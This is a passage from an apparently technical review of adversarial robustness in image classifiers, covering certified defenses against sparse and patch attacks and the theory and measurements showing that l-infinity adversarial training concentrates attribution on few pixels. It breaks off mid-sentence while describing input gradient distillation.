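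The table compares the two designs, including a tighter analysis of randomized ablation by Jia and colleagues. The partition results use the run-off.

| Data | Defense | Accuracy on unaltered images | Median certified pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ablation, original | 96.7% | 8 |
| MNIST | Ablation, tighter analysis | 93.1% | 10 |
| MNIST | Partition | 96.1% | 10 |
| MNIST | Partition, most robust setting | 87.2% | 12 |
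| CIFAR-10 | Ablation, original | 78.3% | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ablation, tighter analysis | 64.7% | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Partition | 75.0% | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Partition, most robust setting | 62.4% | 13 |

The most robust setting on CIFAR-10 divided 1,024 pixels among 115 models, so each model classified images into ten categories using about nine pixels. Hammoudeh and Lowd gave each model pixels spaced at regular intervals across the image. Neighboring pixels carry much the same information, so nine scattered pixels give a model more information than nine adjacent ones. Compared with a random division, this raised certified accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points. Certified accuracy is the share of test cases the classifier gets right with a guarantee at the stated budget.

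This design prevents any single pixel from having a large share of the attribution, but it doesn't spread the attribution evenly over all pixels. Suppose that each of the 115 models relied on just one of its nine pixels, and that all of them voted for the same label. An attribution method that credits every model equally would give 115 pixels a share of 0.9% each and the other 909 pixels nothing. The Gini index would be 0.89, yet the decision would stay the same after any 57 pixel changes.

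### Stickers

A sticker on a road sign changes many pixels, but all in one place. A square that covers 2% of a 224-by-224 photograph contains about 1,000 pixels, far more than the 16 that randomized ablation certifies for the median ImageNet photograph. Defenses against such patches can certify more changed pixels because they only have to handle pixels that are next to one another.

In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) first examined why small patches can fool image classifiers. A typical image network computes scores at many positions and averages them. In ResNet-50, a common network of this kind, each local score depends on a region of 483 by 483 pixels, which is larger than the image, so a patch can influence almost all the scores. A patch covering 3% of the image made 99.9% of final answers wrong, although the share of wrong local answers rose by only 24.5 percentage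 points. The patch produced a few extremely large scores, which dominated the average.

PatchGuard limits both effects. Each local score in its network depends on only 17 × 17 pixels, so a 2% patch can reach at most a block of 6 × 6 = 36 of the 26 × 26 = 676 scores. The defense then applies truncation to regions instead of single inputs. For each class, it sets negative scores to zero, finds the block with the most evidence for that class, discards it and adds up the rest. If an attacker creates strong evidence for a wrong class, the defense discards it with the block, and weak evidence isn't enough to make that class win.

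On ImageNet, PatchGuard classified 54.6% of unaltered photographs correctly and certified 26.0% against a patch covering 2% of the image. Most of the loss in accuracy came from the small regions, because the undefended ResNet-50 got 76.1% right and the undefended network with small regions got only 56.5%. On ImageNette, which has only ten of the ImageNet classes, PatchGuard classified 95.0% correctly and certified 86.7%.

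PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal introduced in 2022, works with any image classifier. It covers parts of the photograph with masks, chosen so that at least one hides the patch wherever it is. It certifies a clean photograph if the classifier gives the correct label under every mask and every pair of masks.

To see why this is enough, suppose someone adds a patch to a certified photograph. When a mask hides the patch, the classifier gives the correct label, and adding any second mask doesn't change it. If another mask leaves part of the patch visible and the classifier gives a wrong label, one of the possible second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label. PatchCleanser can therefore reject the wrong label, because it changes under at least one second mask.

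*PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) still called PatchCleanser the state of the art for photographs with one label. The next table gives ImageNet results for a 2% patch from Xiang and colleagues, *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) and *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026). VOT takes a vote over parts of the photograph, and PatchCURE is a faster defence related to PatchCleanser.

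| Defense | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% |
| VOT | 71.4% | 41.2% |
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| CertMask | 84.5% | 75.5% |

Better networks explain part of the progress since 2020, because all the entries except PatchGuard use vision transformers. But PatchCleanser still certified 53.0%, twice PatchGuard's figure, when it used a newer version of ResNet-50 instead of a vision transformer.

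CertMask's 75.5% is doubtful as a guarantee. The defense applies single masks, placed so that exactly six hide any patch. If the classifier's answers under these masks disagree and one label appears exactly six times, CertMask returns that label. Otherwise it returns the most common one. Suppose a patch fools the classifier under all but one of the masks that don't hide it. The correct label then appears seven times, six from the masks that hide the patch and one from the exception, so CertMask returns the most common label, which can be the attacker's. The published rule doesn't exclude this case, so PatchCleanser's 62.1% is the highest figure in the table with a convincing proof.

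MRCert certifies fewer clean photographs than PatchCURE because it also guarantees that it can certify every patched version of those photographs. In use, a photograph may already carry a patch when it arrives, and Zhou and colleagues prove that PatchCURE can't certify a patched photograph that fools the underlying classifier. MRCert can, but its guarantee requires the classifier to label the photograph correctly under every combination of up to four masks. Only 15.6% of ImageNet photographs met that condition for a 2% patch.

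### When a fragment isn't enough

The voting and masking defences all need a classifier that can decide from part of the input, which is impossible for some tasks. If the correct answer is yes when exactly one of two switches is on, and each switch is independently on half the time, a model that reads only one switch can do no better than chance. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that dividing the inputs always loses this kind of information, because no model can combine two inputs from different sets.

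A defense can also cap each input's effect without any voters. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) describes each class by a collection of boxes, where a box gives every input an allowed range. If the distance to a box is the number of inputs outside their range, changing one input alters any distance by at most one, however extreme the new value. The paper reports better guarantees than earlier defenses on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) leaves the classifier unchanged and computes tighter bounds on how much a few changed pixels can affect its output. These bounds made an existing checker about three times faster on its hardest tests.

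These methods don't require the classifier to decide from a fragment of the input, but the classes still have to differ in many inputs. Pal and colleagues prove a related condition on the data. Suppose each of n inputs runs from 0 to 1, and some classifier withstands changes to r of them with an error of at most δ. Then for at least one class, all but a fraction δ of the cases lie in a region of volume at most C·e^(−r²/n), where C depends on the classifier. For 784 pixels and 100 changes, the exponential is about three millionths, so the class must occupy a tiny part of the image space. For eight changes it is 0.92, so the theorem restricts the data very little at the budgets that voting defenses certify.

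On traffic signs, a lack of redundancy limits how many images a defence can certify. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied PatchCleanser to German road signs, with patches that covered 2.4% of the image. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 classified 99.2% of unaltered signs correctly, but the defence certified only 4.8%. With a smaller network, it certified 1.7%, and none of the 651 speed-limit signs. That network's error rate was about 3% with a mask near the border, but 50% to 59% with each of the four central masks. The central masks hide the digits, and without them the signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same.

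Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on signs covered by pairs of the defence's own masks. Certified accuracy rose to 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.5% for the smaller network. With the defence in place, ResNet-50's accuracy on unaltered signs fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. Many signs therefore contained enough information outside the masks, but ordinary training hadn't taught the networks to use it. The results come from one training run per setting and 2,000 test images. Further training can't help when a pair of masks hides everything that distinguishes one sign from another.

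## Why can withstanding small changes to every input favour reliance on a few?

Relying on many inputs protects a classifier only if the attacker cannot change most of them. If the attacker can change every input slightly, each extra input that the classifier uses gives the attacker one more to exploit. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), and it became known as the linear explanation of why tiny changes fool classifiers.

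A digital photograph usually stores each pixel in 8 bits, which discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range from black to white. A classifier has no good reason to react to changes smaller than that. But a linear classifier adds up the effects of all its inputs. If it has n weights with an average absolute value of m, an attacker who moves every input by ε in the harmful direction changes the score by

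ε·m·n.

If a linear classifier's weights have an average magnitude of m = 0.01 and every input changes by ε = 0.004, its weighted sum can shift by 0.03 for a digit image with 784 pixels and by 6 for a color photograph with 150,528 inputs, although no pixel visibly changes in either. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on unaltered digits and 99% after they shifted every pixel by a quarter of its range.

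Under the formula, spreading is a weakness only when the classifier also uses inputs that carry little signal. When the inputs are equally strong, as in the earlier example, the margin can grow as fast as the attack.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks have the same weakness because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this. A ReLU network is linear in pieces, and the study found that an attacked input usually lies on a different piece from the original. The path between them also crosses more pieces than a path in a random direction. This rules out exact linearity, but the slope may change little from one piece to the next, which a count of pieces doesn't measure. When only very small changes to the input were allowed, the attacks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues succeeded about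 as often as the gradient alone predicted.

### Are larger images easier to attack?

A gradient of Euclidean length 1 has an l_1 norm of √d if it is spread evenly over d inputs, so an l_infinity attack of fixed size does more damage as d grows. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues make this argument for networks at the start of training, when the weights are still random. Enlarging an image from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels multiplies the number of inputs by 39 and the damage by about 6.

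Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, used l_2 attacks to test the effect of image size. They shrank pictures of seeds, food and AI-generated scenes to four sizes and trained 192 networks. For each network, they measured the mean squared change per pixel that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each size, this threshold fell about 6-fold for food, 15-fold for seeds and 23-fold for generated scenes as the images grew from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400.

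If the l_2 distance to the decision boundary had stayed the same, the mean squared change would have fallen 39-fold, because the same total squared change would be divided among 39 times as many inputs. The actual falls were smaller, so the l_2 distance rose by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.6. Larger images were therefore harder to attack when measured by l_2 distance, even though they needed a smaller change per pixel.

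Some theories hold that such attacks are unavoidable in high dimensions. They assume that each class's images spread widely through the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found instead that each class occupies a region whose volume shrinks at least exponentially with the number of pixels.

A simple construction also suggests that large images needn't be more vulnerable per pixel. A classifier for 256 × 256 images could average each block of 4 × 4 pixels and pass the result to a classifier for 64 × 64 images. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so the combined classifier would be at least as robust by this measure as the small one. The decline in the experiments is therefore avoidable in principle and reflects the classifiers that training finds.

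### One reliable input and ten thousand weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows with a simple model why ordinary training benefits from using weak inputs. There are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. One strong input equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of d weak inputs follows a bell curve with mean η·y and standard deviation 1, independently of the others.

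Let d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The sign of a single weak input is right only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 keeps the mean at 0.03 but cuts the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01, because independent noise mostly cancels. The mean is then three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so the sign of the average is right 99.87% of the time.

An attacker can shift every weak input by 0.06 toward the wrong class. These changes don't cancel, so the average also shifts by 0.06, its mean becomes −0.03, and its accuracy falls to 0.13%. The same shift only moves the strong input from 1 to 0.94, or from −1 to −0.94, so its sign stays the same.

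| Shift allowed in every input | Accuracy of the average | Accuracy of the strong input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.87% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 97.7% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 84.1% | 95% |
| 0.03 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.06 | 0.13% | 95% |

Concentration pays only above a budget of about 0.014. Below that, the average is more accurate even under attack.

Combining both kinds of evidence doesn't help much. The most accurate classifier for unaltered data gives the strong input a weight of 2.94 and each weak input a weight of 0.06. It is right 99.95% of the time, but the strong input has only 0.5% of the total weight. A shift of 0.06 in every input reduces accuracy to about 0.5%.

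Tsipras and colleagues prove that no other classifier can avoid this trade-off. Let p be the probability that the strong input is right, and let the budget be at least 2η. A classifier with an accuracy of at least 1 − δ on unaltered data then has an accuracy under attack of at most

δ · p/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, the factor is 19, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered data can be at most 19% accurate under attack. If it is 96% accurate on unaltered data, the limit is 76%.

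The proof relies on some attacked cases being indistinguishable from unaltered cases of the other class. If a case of class +1 has a correct strong input and the attack shifts its weak inputs by 2η, it looks exactly like an unaltered case of class −1 whose strong input is wrong. The classifier must give both the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. The strong input is right in 95% of cases and wrong in 5%, so for every 19 percentage points of accuracy that a classifier gains under attack in this way, it loses one point on unaltered data.

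A second theorem shows that the training method matters. It assumes that the weak inputs are slightly stronger, with a mean of at least 0.04 when there are 10,000 of them, and that the strong input's accuracy, p, is at most 97.5%. An ordinary support vector machine then gets more than 99% of unaltered cases right but less than 1% of attacked ones. If the same machine is trained against attacks, its accuracy is p on both, for any attack budget below 1.

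The robust classifier fails against an attacker who can change any one input freely. Reversing the strong input, a change of l_1 size 2, makes every correct decision wrong and lowers accuracy from 95% to 0. A change of the same l_1 size to the weak inputs would move their average by only 0.0002 and leave the average's accuracy at 99.86%. The average is also more robust in l_2, where a typical case lies 3 units from its decision boundary, compared with 1 for the strong input.

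The model treats each signal as a single input, but a strong signal in a photograph may be a shape covering many pixels. Tsipras and colleagues still found a similar pattern in a linear classifier for handwritten 5s and 7s. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels weakly correlated with the label, while training against attacks gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a cutoff. Ordinary training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier. Adding more pixels made it more accurate but less robust.

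### How training removes weak inputs

Chalasani and colleagues analyze a single training step to explain how training comes to favour the strong input. They consider a linear score w·x and a convex loss that rises as the score gets worse, such as the logistic or hinge loss. They center each input so that its averages in the two classes are equal in size and opposite in sign. The strength of input i, written a_i, is the average of y·x_i. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, a_i is 0.9 for the strong input and 0.03 for each weak one.

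After an l_infinity attack with budget ε, a training step of unit size changes the weight w_i by

g'·(y·x_i − ε·sign(w_i)),

where g' is the slope of the loss at the attacked case. The term y·x_i moves the weight in the direction of the input's link to the label. The other term always pulls the weight toward zero, with the same force for every input.

Suppose that input i is independent of the others within each class and that its weight has the correct sign. The theorem implies that the weight's absolute value grows on average by at most ḡ'·(|a_i| − ε) per step, where ḡ' is the average slope. If the input's strength |a_i| is below the budget ε, its weight therefore shrinks on average, and it shrinks faster the further the strength is below the budget. With a budget of 0.06, the bound is −0.03·ḡ' for the weak inputs and 0.84·ḡ' for the strong one. A weight of exactly zero first grows slightly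 because nothing counteracts the growth yet, so the weights of weak inputs tend to fluctuate near zero rather than stay at exactly zero.

The threshold is a budget of 0.03, which is also where the average of the weak inputs becomes no better than chance.

The theorem describes the expected direction of one training step, not the weights at the end of training. For a group of correlated inputs, it covers only a weighted average over the group. Nearly all pixels in a photograph are correlated, so the group may be the whole image, in which case the theorem doesn't determine which pixels lose weight. If an input's weight does fall to zero in a linear classifier, its attribution under integrated gradients is also zero.

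Chalasani and colleagues also connect attacks to the stability of attribution. They attribute the change in loss to each input using integrated gradients, with the unaltered case as the baseline, and add up the absolute values. For the same classifiers, the loss under the worst l_infinity attack equals the ordinary loss plus the largest such sum that any change within the budget can produce. The worst change raises the loss through every input that has nonzero weight, so all the attributions have the same sign and, by completeness, add up to the rise in loss. Training against attacks therefore limits this sum, but the equality doesn't by itself require few inputs to share it.

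An l_1 penalty on the weights is only a rough substitute for this kind of training, because the penalty, unlike the effect of an attack, doesn't fade as the margin grows. Goodfellow and colleagues got good results on handwritten digits by training a network with a budget of 0.25. When they instead put an l_1 penalty on its first layer, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too strong, and the network's error on the training data stayed above 5%.

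### The same threshold in linear regression

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) concerns classifiers' close relatives, which predict a number instead of a class. The effect of an l_infinity attack on them takes only a short calculation. If the prediction error is r = y − w·x, the attacker can raise its absolute value by ε·‖w‖_1. The squared loss becomes

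(|r| + ε·‖w‖_1)² = r² + 2ε·|r|·‖w‖_1 + ε²·‖w‖_1².

LASSO adds a fixed multiple of the l_1 norm to the squared error. Here the multiple depends on the size of the error, and there is an extra squared term. Comparing the slopes at w = 0 shows that the best weights are all zero exactly when every input satisfies

|average of y·x_i| ≤ ε · average of |y|.

If y is always +1 or −1, this condition becomes |a_i| ≤ ε, the threshold in the theorem of Chalasani and colleagues.

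If there are more inputs than training cases, the weights may be able to fit every case exactly. An exact fit is still the best choice under attack if the budget ε is small enough. Allowing a small error raises the loss by an amount proportional to ε, while the smaller weights it permits lower the loss only by an amount proportional to ε². Among the exact fits, those with the smallest l_1 norm have the lowest loss under attack. At least one of these has no more nonzero weights than there are training cases, so with 100 cases and 10,000 inputs it uses at most 100 inputs.

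### Networks with a hidden layer

These results don't cover nonlinear networks. Lunk and colleagues study ReLU networks with one hidden layer and two classes. Their networks minimize

loss + ε·V + λ·(penalty on the weights).

V measures how far an attacker can push the score in the wrong direction within the budget, averaged over the training cases and divided by ε. For small budgets, V is roughly the average dual norm of the gradient, which is the l_1 norm for l_infinity attacks.

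In the theorem, the number of training cases n and the number of hidden units grow without limit, while ε and λ shrink toward zero at the same rate. They must not shrink too fast. One suitable choice is as many hidden units as cases, with ε and λ both equal to n^(−1/3), which gives a budget of 0.01 for a million cases. A subsequence of the trained networks then approaches a classifier f with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all such classifiers, f has the smallest value of

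average of ‖∇f(x)‖_1 + α·(complexity of f).

Here α is the limit of λ/ε, and the complexity of f is the smallest weight penalty with which an infinitely wide network can represent f. As the budget shrinks, the loss comes to outweigh both penalties, so the penalties affect the choice only among classifiers that tie for the lowest loss.

For a linear classifier, the quantity to minimize is ‖w‖_1 + α·‖w‖_2, which favors sparse weights. For a classifier with a curved decision boundary, two inputs and evenly spread data, the average l_1 norm of the gradient is proportional to the boundary's horizontal extent plus its vertical extent, if the score rises by the same amount everywhere along the boundary. In a strip of width 1, this sum is 1 for a boundary that runs straight across and 2 for one that crosses at 45 degrees. Along the boundary with the smaller sum, the gradient involves only one input.

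But the gradient penalty is the same whether the boundary runs between two fixed points as a diagonal or as a staircase. The penalty therefore favours reliance on one input only where the data leave the boundary free to move.

With cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers are trained on, l_infinity and l_2 attacks lead to the same limit as the attack budget shrinks to zero. Lunk and colleagues list cross-entropy among the losses that meet their conditions, and they assume that data can occur everywhere in the region they consider. Because cross-entropy is strictly convex, at most one function in their class can then have the lowest expected loss, so there are no ties for the attack to break. Other losses, such as |f(x) − y|, allow ties where both classes are equally likely, and the paper's illustration uses data with a strip in which the best classifier isn't unique. At a fixed budget,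 training does trade off the penalty against the loss, which may be why trained networks show the effect, but the theorem covers only vanishing budgets.

The theorem also assumes that training comes very close to the lowest value of the objective, which gradient descent may not achieve. The objective matches standard adversarial training only for special losses. Lunk and colleagues expect the result to extend to more classes and to certain deep networks but haven't proved this.

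### Weak signals under l_2 attacks

Training against l_2 attacks can also make a network ignore weak inputs, even though the l_2 norm doesn't depend on the choice of axes. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) trained small networks to compress 100 inputs into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Such a network can represent more than 20 inputs by letting their representations overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes little error if only a few inputs are active at once.

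In one experiment, 30 inputs had values of up to 6 and the other 70 had values of up to 0.2. Elimadi tried four settings, in which between 10% and 22% of the inputs were active on average. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 inputs with small values in all four settings, while ordinary training kept all 100 inputs in the two settings with the fewest active inputs.

This outcome is unsurprising given the set-up. The attacker's budget was 10% of the average length of the input vector, or roughly 1, which is about five times the largest value of a weak input. The attacker could therefore overwhelm any weak input. Ignoring a weak input adds at most 0.04 to the network's squared error, compared with up to 36 for a strong input. Dropping a signal also meant dropping an input, because each signal was a single input. If the signals had been patterns across all 100 inputs, a network that kept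 only 30 signals could still have depended on every input.

Even when all inputs were equally strong, adversarial training dropped more of them than ordinary training did. Elimadi found that the dropped inputs tended to overlap more harmfully with others. However, the four settings came from the range where this difference appears, and the networks reconstructed their inputs instead of classifying them.

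### Does imposed sparsity bring robustness?

If robust training concentrates reliance, forcing a classifier to use fewer inputs might make it robust. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, tried this with a linear classifier for handwritten 1s and 7s. They set the smallest third of its weights to zero, retrained it, and repeated the process 16 times, until only about 2 of its 784 weights were left. Consistent with the dual norms, sparser versions generally withstood l_infinity attacks better but didn't become more robust to l_2 attacks. The l_infinity gains lasted until the classifier was too sparse to classify even unaltered digits well. After one round of pruning, the average l_2 change needed to fool it had already fallen from 2.010 to 2.001.

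In deep networks, by contrast, removing connections increased robustness to both kinds of attack up to a point, but removing more reduced it. Guo and colleagues also tested two heavily pruned networks from an earlier paper.

| Network for handwritten digits | Connections removed | Accuracy under l_infinity attack | Average l_2 change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | none | 26.6% | 1.39 |
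| Fully connected | 98.2% | 38.2% | 1.11 |
| Convolutional | none | 78.9% | 2.72 |
| Convolutional | 99.1% | 67.9% | 1.74 |

These l_infinity figures come from a one-step attack, so a stronger attacker might do more damage.

Guo and colleagues support the link with a theorem showing that an upper bound on a network's sensitivity falls as more of its connections are randomly removed. But in the proof, this reduction comes from the chance that every unit in the last hidden layer switches off. A network in that state is insensitive because it ignores its input. The theorem also leaves out the margin, which may shrink along with the sensitivity. And a network can lose most of its internal connections and still use every pixel.

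Another approach simplifies the image before classifying it. In *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018) describe an image as a sum of N wavelets (small localized patterns) and keep only the K strongest. For a linear classifier with random weights, they prove that this filter reduces the effect of an l_infinity attack to about K/N of its original size if the attacker doesn't know about the filter. An attacker who does know can do somewhat more damage.

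In tests on handwritten 3s and 7s, changing each pixel by an eighth of its range reduced an unprotected classifier's accuracy from 98.2% to 0. When the filter kept only 2% of the wavelets, accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point if the attacker didn't know about the filter and 4 if the attacker did. The proof assumes that the attack doesn't change which wavelets are strongest. An attacker who can change a few pixels a lot might create a strong new wavelet that gets past the filter. Each wavelet also covers several pixels, and the filter keeps different wavelets for different images, so the classifier may still use much of the image.

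Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, compress images with principal component analysis, which describes each image by how strongly it matches a set of patterns learned from the data. A small network then classifies the image from this description. They compare ordinary patterns, which can use every pixel, with sparse ones, which each use about 5% of the pixels. When a one-step attack shifted every pixel in images of handwritten digits by up to 0.1 of its range, accuracy fell below 80% with ordinary patterns but stayed above 95% with sparse ones. At 0.2, accuracy was near chance with ordinary patterns and around 70% with sparse ones.

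The l_1 norm partly explains this. A pattern of Euclidean length 1 has an l_1 norm of 28 if it is spread evenly over 784 pixels, but only about 6 if it is spread evenly over 39. An l_infinity attack can therefore change the strength of the sparse pattern much less than that of the dense one.

Steunou and colleagues also found that sparse patterns helped against l_2 attacks, most clearly in telling photographs of airplanes from photographs of frogs. They attribute this to sparsity too, but their definitions don't support that. Sparse and ordinary patterns both have Euclidean length 1. Ordinary patterns are also at right angles to one another, so compression never increases the l_2 size of a change. Sparse patterns needn't be at right angles, so their worst case is the same or worse. The l_2 improvement must have another cause, such as larger margins or a better choice of patterns.

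The experiments also do not show that the more robust classifier relied on few pixels. It had 100 patterns of about 39 pixels each, which gave it enough connections to use every pixel of a digit about five times.

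## What do trained image networks show, and what does concentration cost them?

The theorems about l_infinity attacks cover linear classifiers and networks with one hidden layer. To see whether deeper networks also concentrate their attribution, Chalasani and colleagues trained each classifier in three ways: ordinarily, against l_infinity attacks, and with an l_1 penalty on its weights. They used convolutional networks for three image datasets and logistic regression for two tabular datasets, one on mushrooms and one on emails. The table shows, relative to ordinary training, the rise in the average Gini index of the integrated-gradients attributions and the percentage points of accuracy lost on unaltered inputs.

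| Data | Rise in Gini, attack training | Accuracy lost | Rise in Gini, l_1 penalty | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06 | 4.7 | 0.008 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.57 | 0.022 | 1.51 |
| Mushroom | 0.06 | 2.5 | 0.06 | 2.6 |
| Spambase | 0.17 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

On the two tabular datasets, the l_1 penalty did about as well as adversarial training, as expected for a linear score. It achieved little in the image networks, because removing a deep network's connections doesn't necessarily remove any pixels. DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values for deep networks, produced the same pattern on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

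The rises for the image networks look small. On MNIST, this is partly because the black background gets zero attribution under either kind of training. If a fifth of the pixels aren't black, a rise of 0.06 over the whole image corresponds to a rise of 0.30 among the non-black pixels.

These results show that attack training concentrates attribution, but Chalasani and colleagues were looking for concise explanations and didn't report accuracy under attack, so the results don't show how much robustness came with it. Lunk and colleagues measured both concentration and robustness on the same networks. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 at several l_infinity budgets, with five random seeds for each, and also examined ResNet-50 networks that another group had trained on ImageNet. Small training budgets kept accuracy on unaltered images close to that of ordinary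 training, but considerably lowered the l_1 norm of the gradient and pushed more of its entries toward zero. The five seeds gave almost identical results.

Calling some of these gradients "sparse" overstates how concentrated they are. Lunk and colleagues also trained a network with one hidden layer to tell frogs from ships. Its gradient's Hoyer sparsity, which runs from 0 for equal entries to 1 for a single nonzero entry, was 0.12 after ordinary training and 0.20 after adversarial training. A gradient spread equally over about 2,400 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 inputs would also score 0.12, and one spread equally over about 2,000 would score 0.20. Independent random numbers from a bell curve would score about 0.21, so even after adversarial training this network's gradient was no more concentrated than noise. The ImageNet networks' gradients were not strictly sparse either, since most entries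 were very small but hardly any were exactly zero.

### A much larger effect in photographs

Chen, Dong and Xie (2023), in *Releasing Inequality Phenomena in L∞-Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation*, found far stronger concentration in ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. The Gini index of the gradient was 0.544 after ordinary training and 0.933 after adversarial training.

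The choice of attribution method made little difference. Integrated gradients gave 0.633 and 0.936, and gradient times input gave 0.605 and 0.942. The adversarially trained network scored 0.947 with a method based on Shapley values and 0.941 with one that averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

If k of d inputs share the attribution equally and the others have none, the Gini index is 1 − k/d. So 0.544 corresponds to 46% of the inputs, and 0.933 to just under 7%, or about 3,400 pixels in a 224 × 224 photograph. The network relies on a small part of the picture, but that part is far too large to guarantee that changing one or two pixels would fool it.

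Chen and colleagues suspect that high resolution explains the size of the effect, because it was smaller on three sets of smaller images.

| Data | Image size | Gini after ordinary training | Gini after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 0.532 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32 | 0.530 | 0.666 |
| TinyImageNet | 64 × 64 | 0.501 | 0.578 |
| ImageNet-100 | 224 × 224 (usual size) | 0.544 | 0.933 |

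Resolution can't be the whole explanation, because the index rose least on TinyImageNet, whose images have four times as many pixels as CIFAR images. The comparison is also confounded, because the number of classes varies and the CIFAR-10 figures come from a larger network, a ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained.

### Attacks in l_2 don't have this effect

The concentration seems to depend on the l_infinity norm rather than on training with altered images in general. In the l_2 test described earlier, Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and Hoyer sparsity declined slightly as the l_2 budget grew. The l_1 norm of the gradient also fell, so the training did make the network less sensitive. Ordinary training with more weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, hardly changed Hoyer sparsity.

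A network with two inputs makes the difference easy to see. Lunk and colleagues generated points in a plane and made both classes equally likely inside a central square, so the data didn't determine where the boundary should run there. After training against l_infinity attacks, parts of the boundary in the square ran parallel to the axes, and only one input mattered along those parts. After training against l_2 attacks, the boundary ran roughly diagonally and both inputs mattered.

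These results agree with the argument from rotation, and they rule out the idea that every kind of robust training concentrates attribution. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on gradient-based attribution, reports that attribution maps from l_2-trained networks were better at emphasizing important features, while maps from l_infinity-trained networks were better at identifying unimportant ones. That is roughly what one would expect if l_infinity training pushes the weak inputs toward zero, though it isn't a measurement of concentration.

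A designer can also choose the degree of concentration more directly. In an example from *Structured Gradient based Interpretations via Norm Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024), the gradient map of an ordinary network had a Gini index of 0.416. Adversarial training with an elastic-net penalty, the mixture of l_1 and squared l_2 that some of the spam filters used, raised it to 0.700. Deleting the small entries of the original map raised it to 0.715, but the edited map did much worse on a test of faithfulness to the network, scoring 17% against 100%. A concentrated map is therefore evidence that the network relies mainly on a few inputs only if nobody has edited the map to make it more concentrated.

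### Noise and colored squares on the important pixels

If a network relies on a small part of the image, damaging that part should impair its predictions more than damaging other parts. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inequality Phenomenon in l∞-Adversarial Training, and Its Unrealized Threats*, found that a few features dominate the predictions of l_infinity-adversarially trained networks, and more so as the perturbations allowed in training get larger. They designed two attacks to exploit this.

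Both attacks use the attacked network's attribution map. The noise attack adds random noise to pixels whose attribution exceeds a threshold, or replaces those pixels with noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, so if pixels run from 0 to 1, a typical disturbance is as large as the difference between black and white. The occlusion attack centers squares of a single color (black, gray or white) on the pixels with the highest attribution. Duan and colleagues report that both attacks easily fool l_infinity-trained networks.

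Chen and colleagues repeated the attacks. On ImageNet-100, the adversarially trained network misclassified about 70% of images when noise was added to the important pixels. With white squares, it misclassified 40.8%, compared with 13.7% for the ordinarily trained network. These rates cover only images that every network in the comparison had classified correctly before the attack, so the difference doesn't just reflect the adversarially trained network's lower accuracy on unaltered images.

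The occlusion attack covers much more than a few pixels. On ImageNet-100 it could place up to ten squares, each 41 pixels wide, which would cover a third of a 224 × 224 photograph if they didn't overlap. On CIFAR-100 the squares were 9 pixels wide, and ten of them could cover 79% of the image. Important pixels tend to lie close together, so many of the squares will overlap.

The attacks are mild in another respect, because the attacker chooses which pixels to change but leaves their new values to chance or a fixed color. An attacker who also chose the values could cause far more errors with the same number of pixels. A low error rate under these attacks therefore doesn't prove that the network can withstand sparse changes, though a high one does show a weakness.

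### Nearly the same robustness with less concentration

Chen and colleagues wanted to remove this weakness without giving up robustness to dense changes. Their method, input gradient distillation, uses a second network that has already gone through ordinary training and stays fixed. While the main network trains on attacked images, the method also compares the two networks' gradients on the unaltered image. The training objective is

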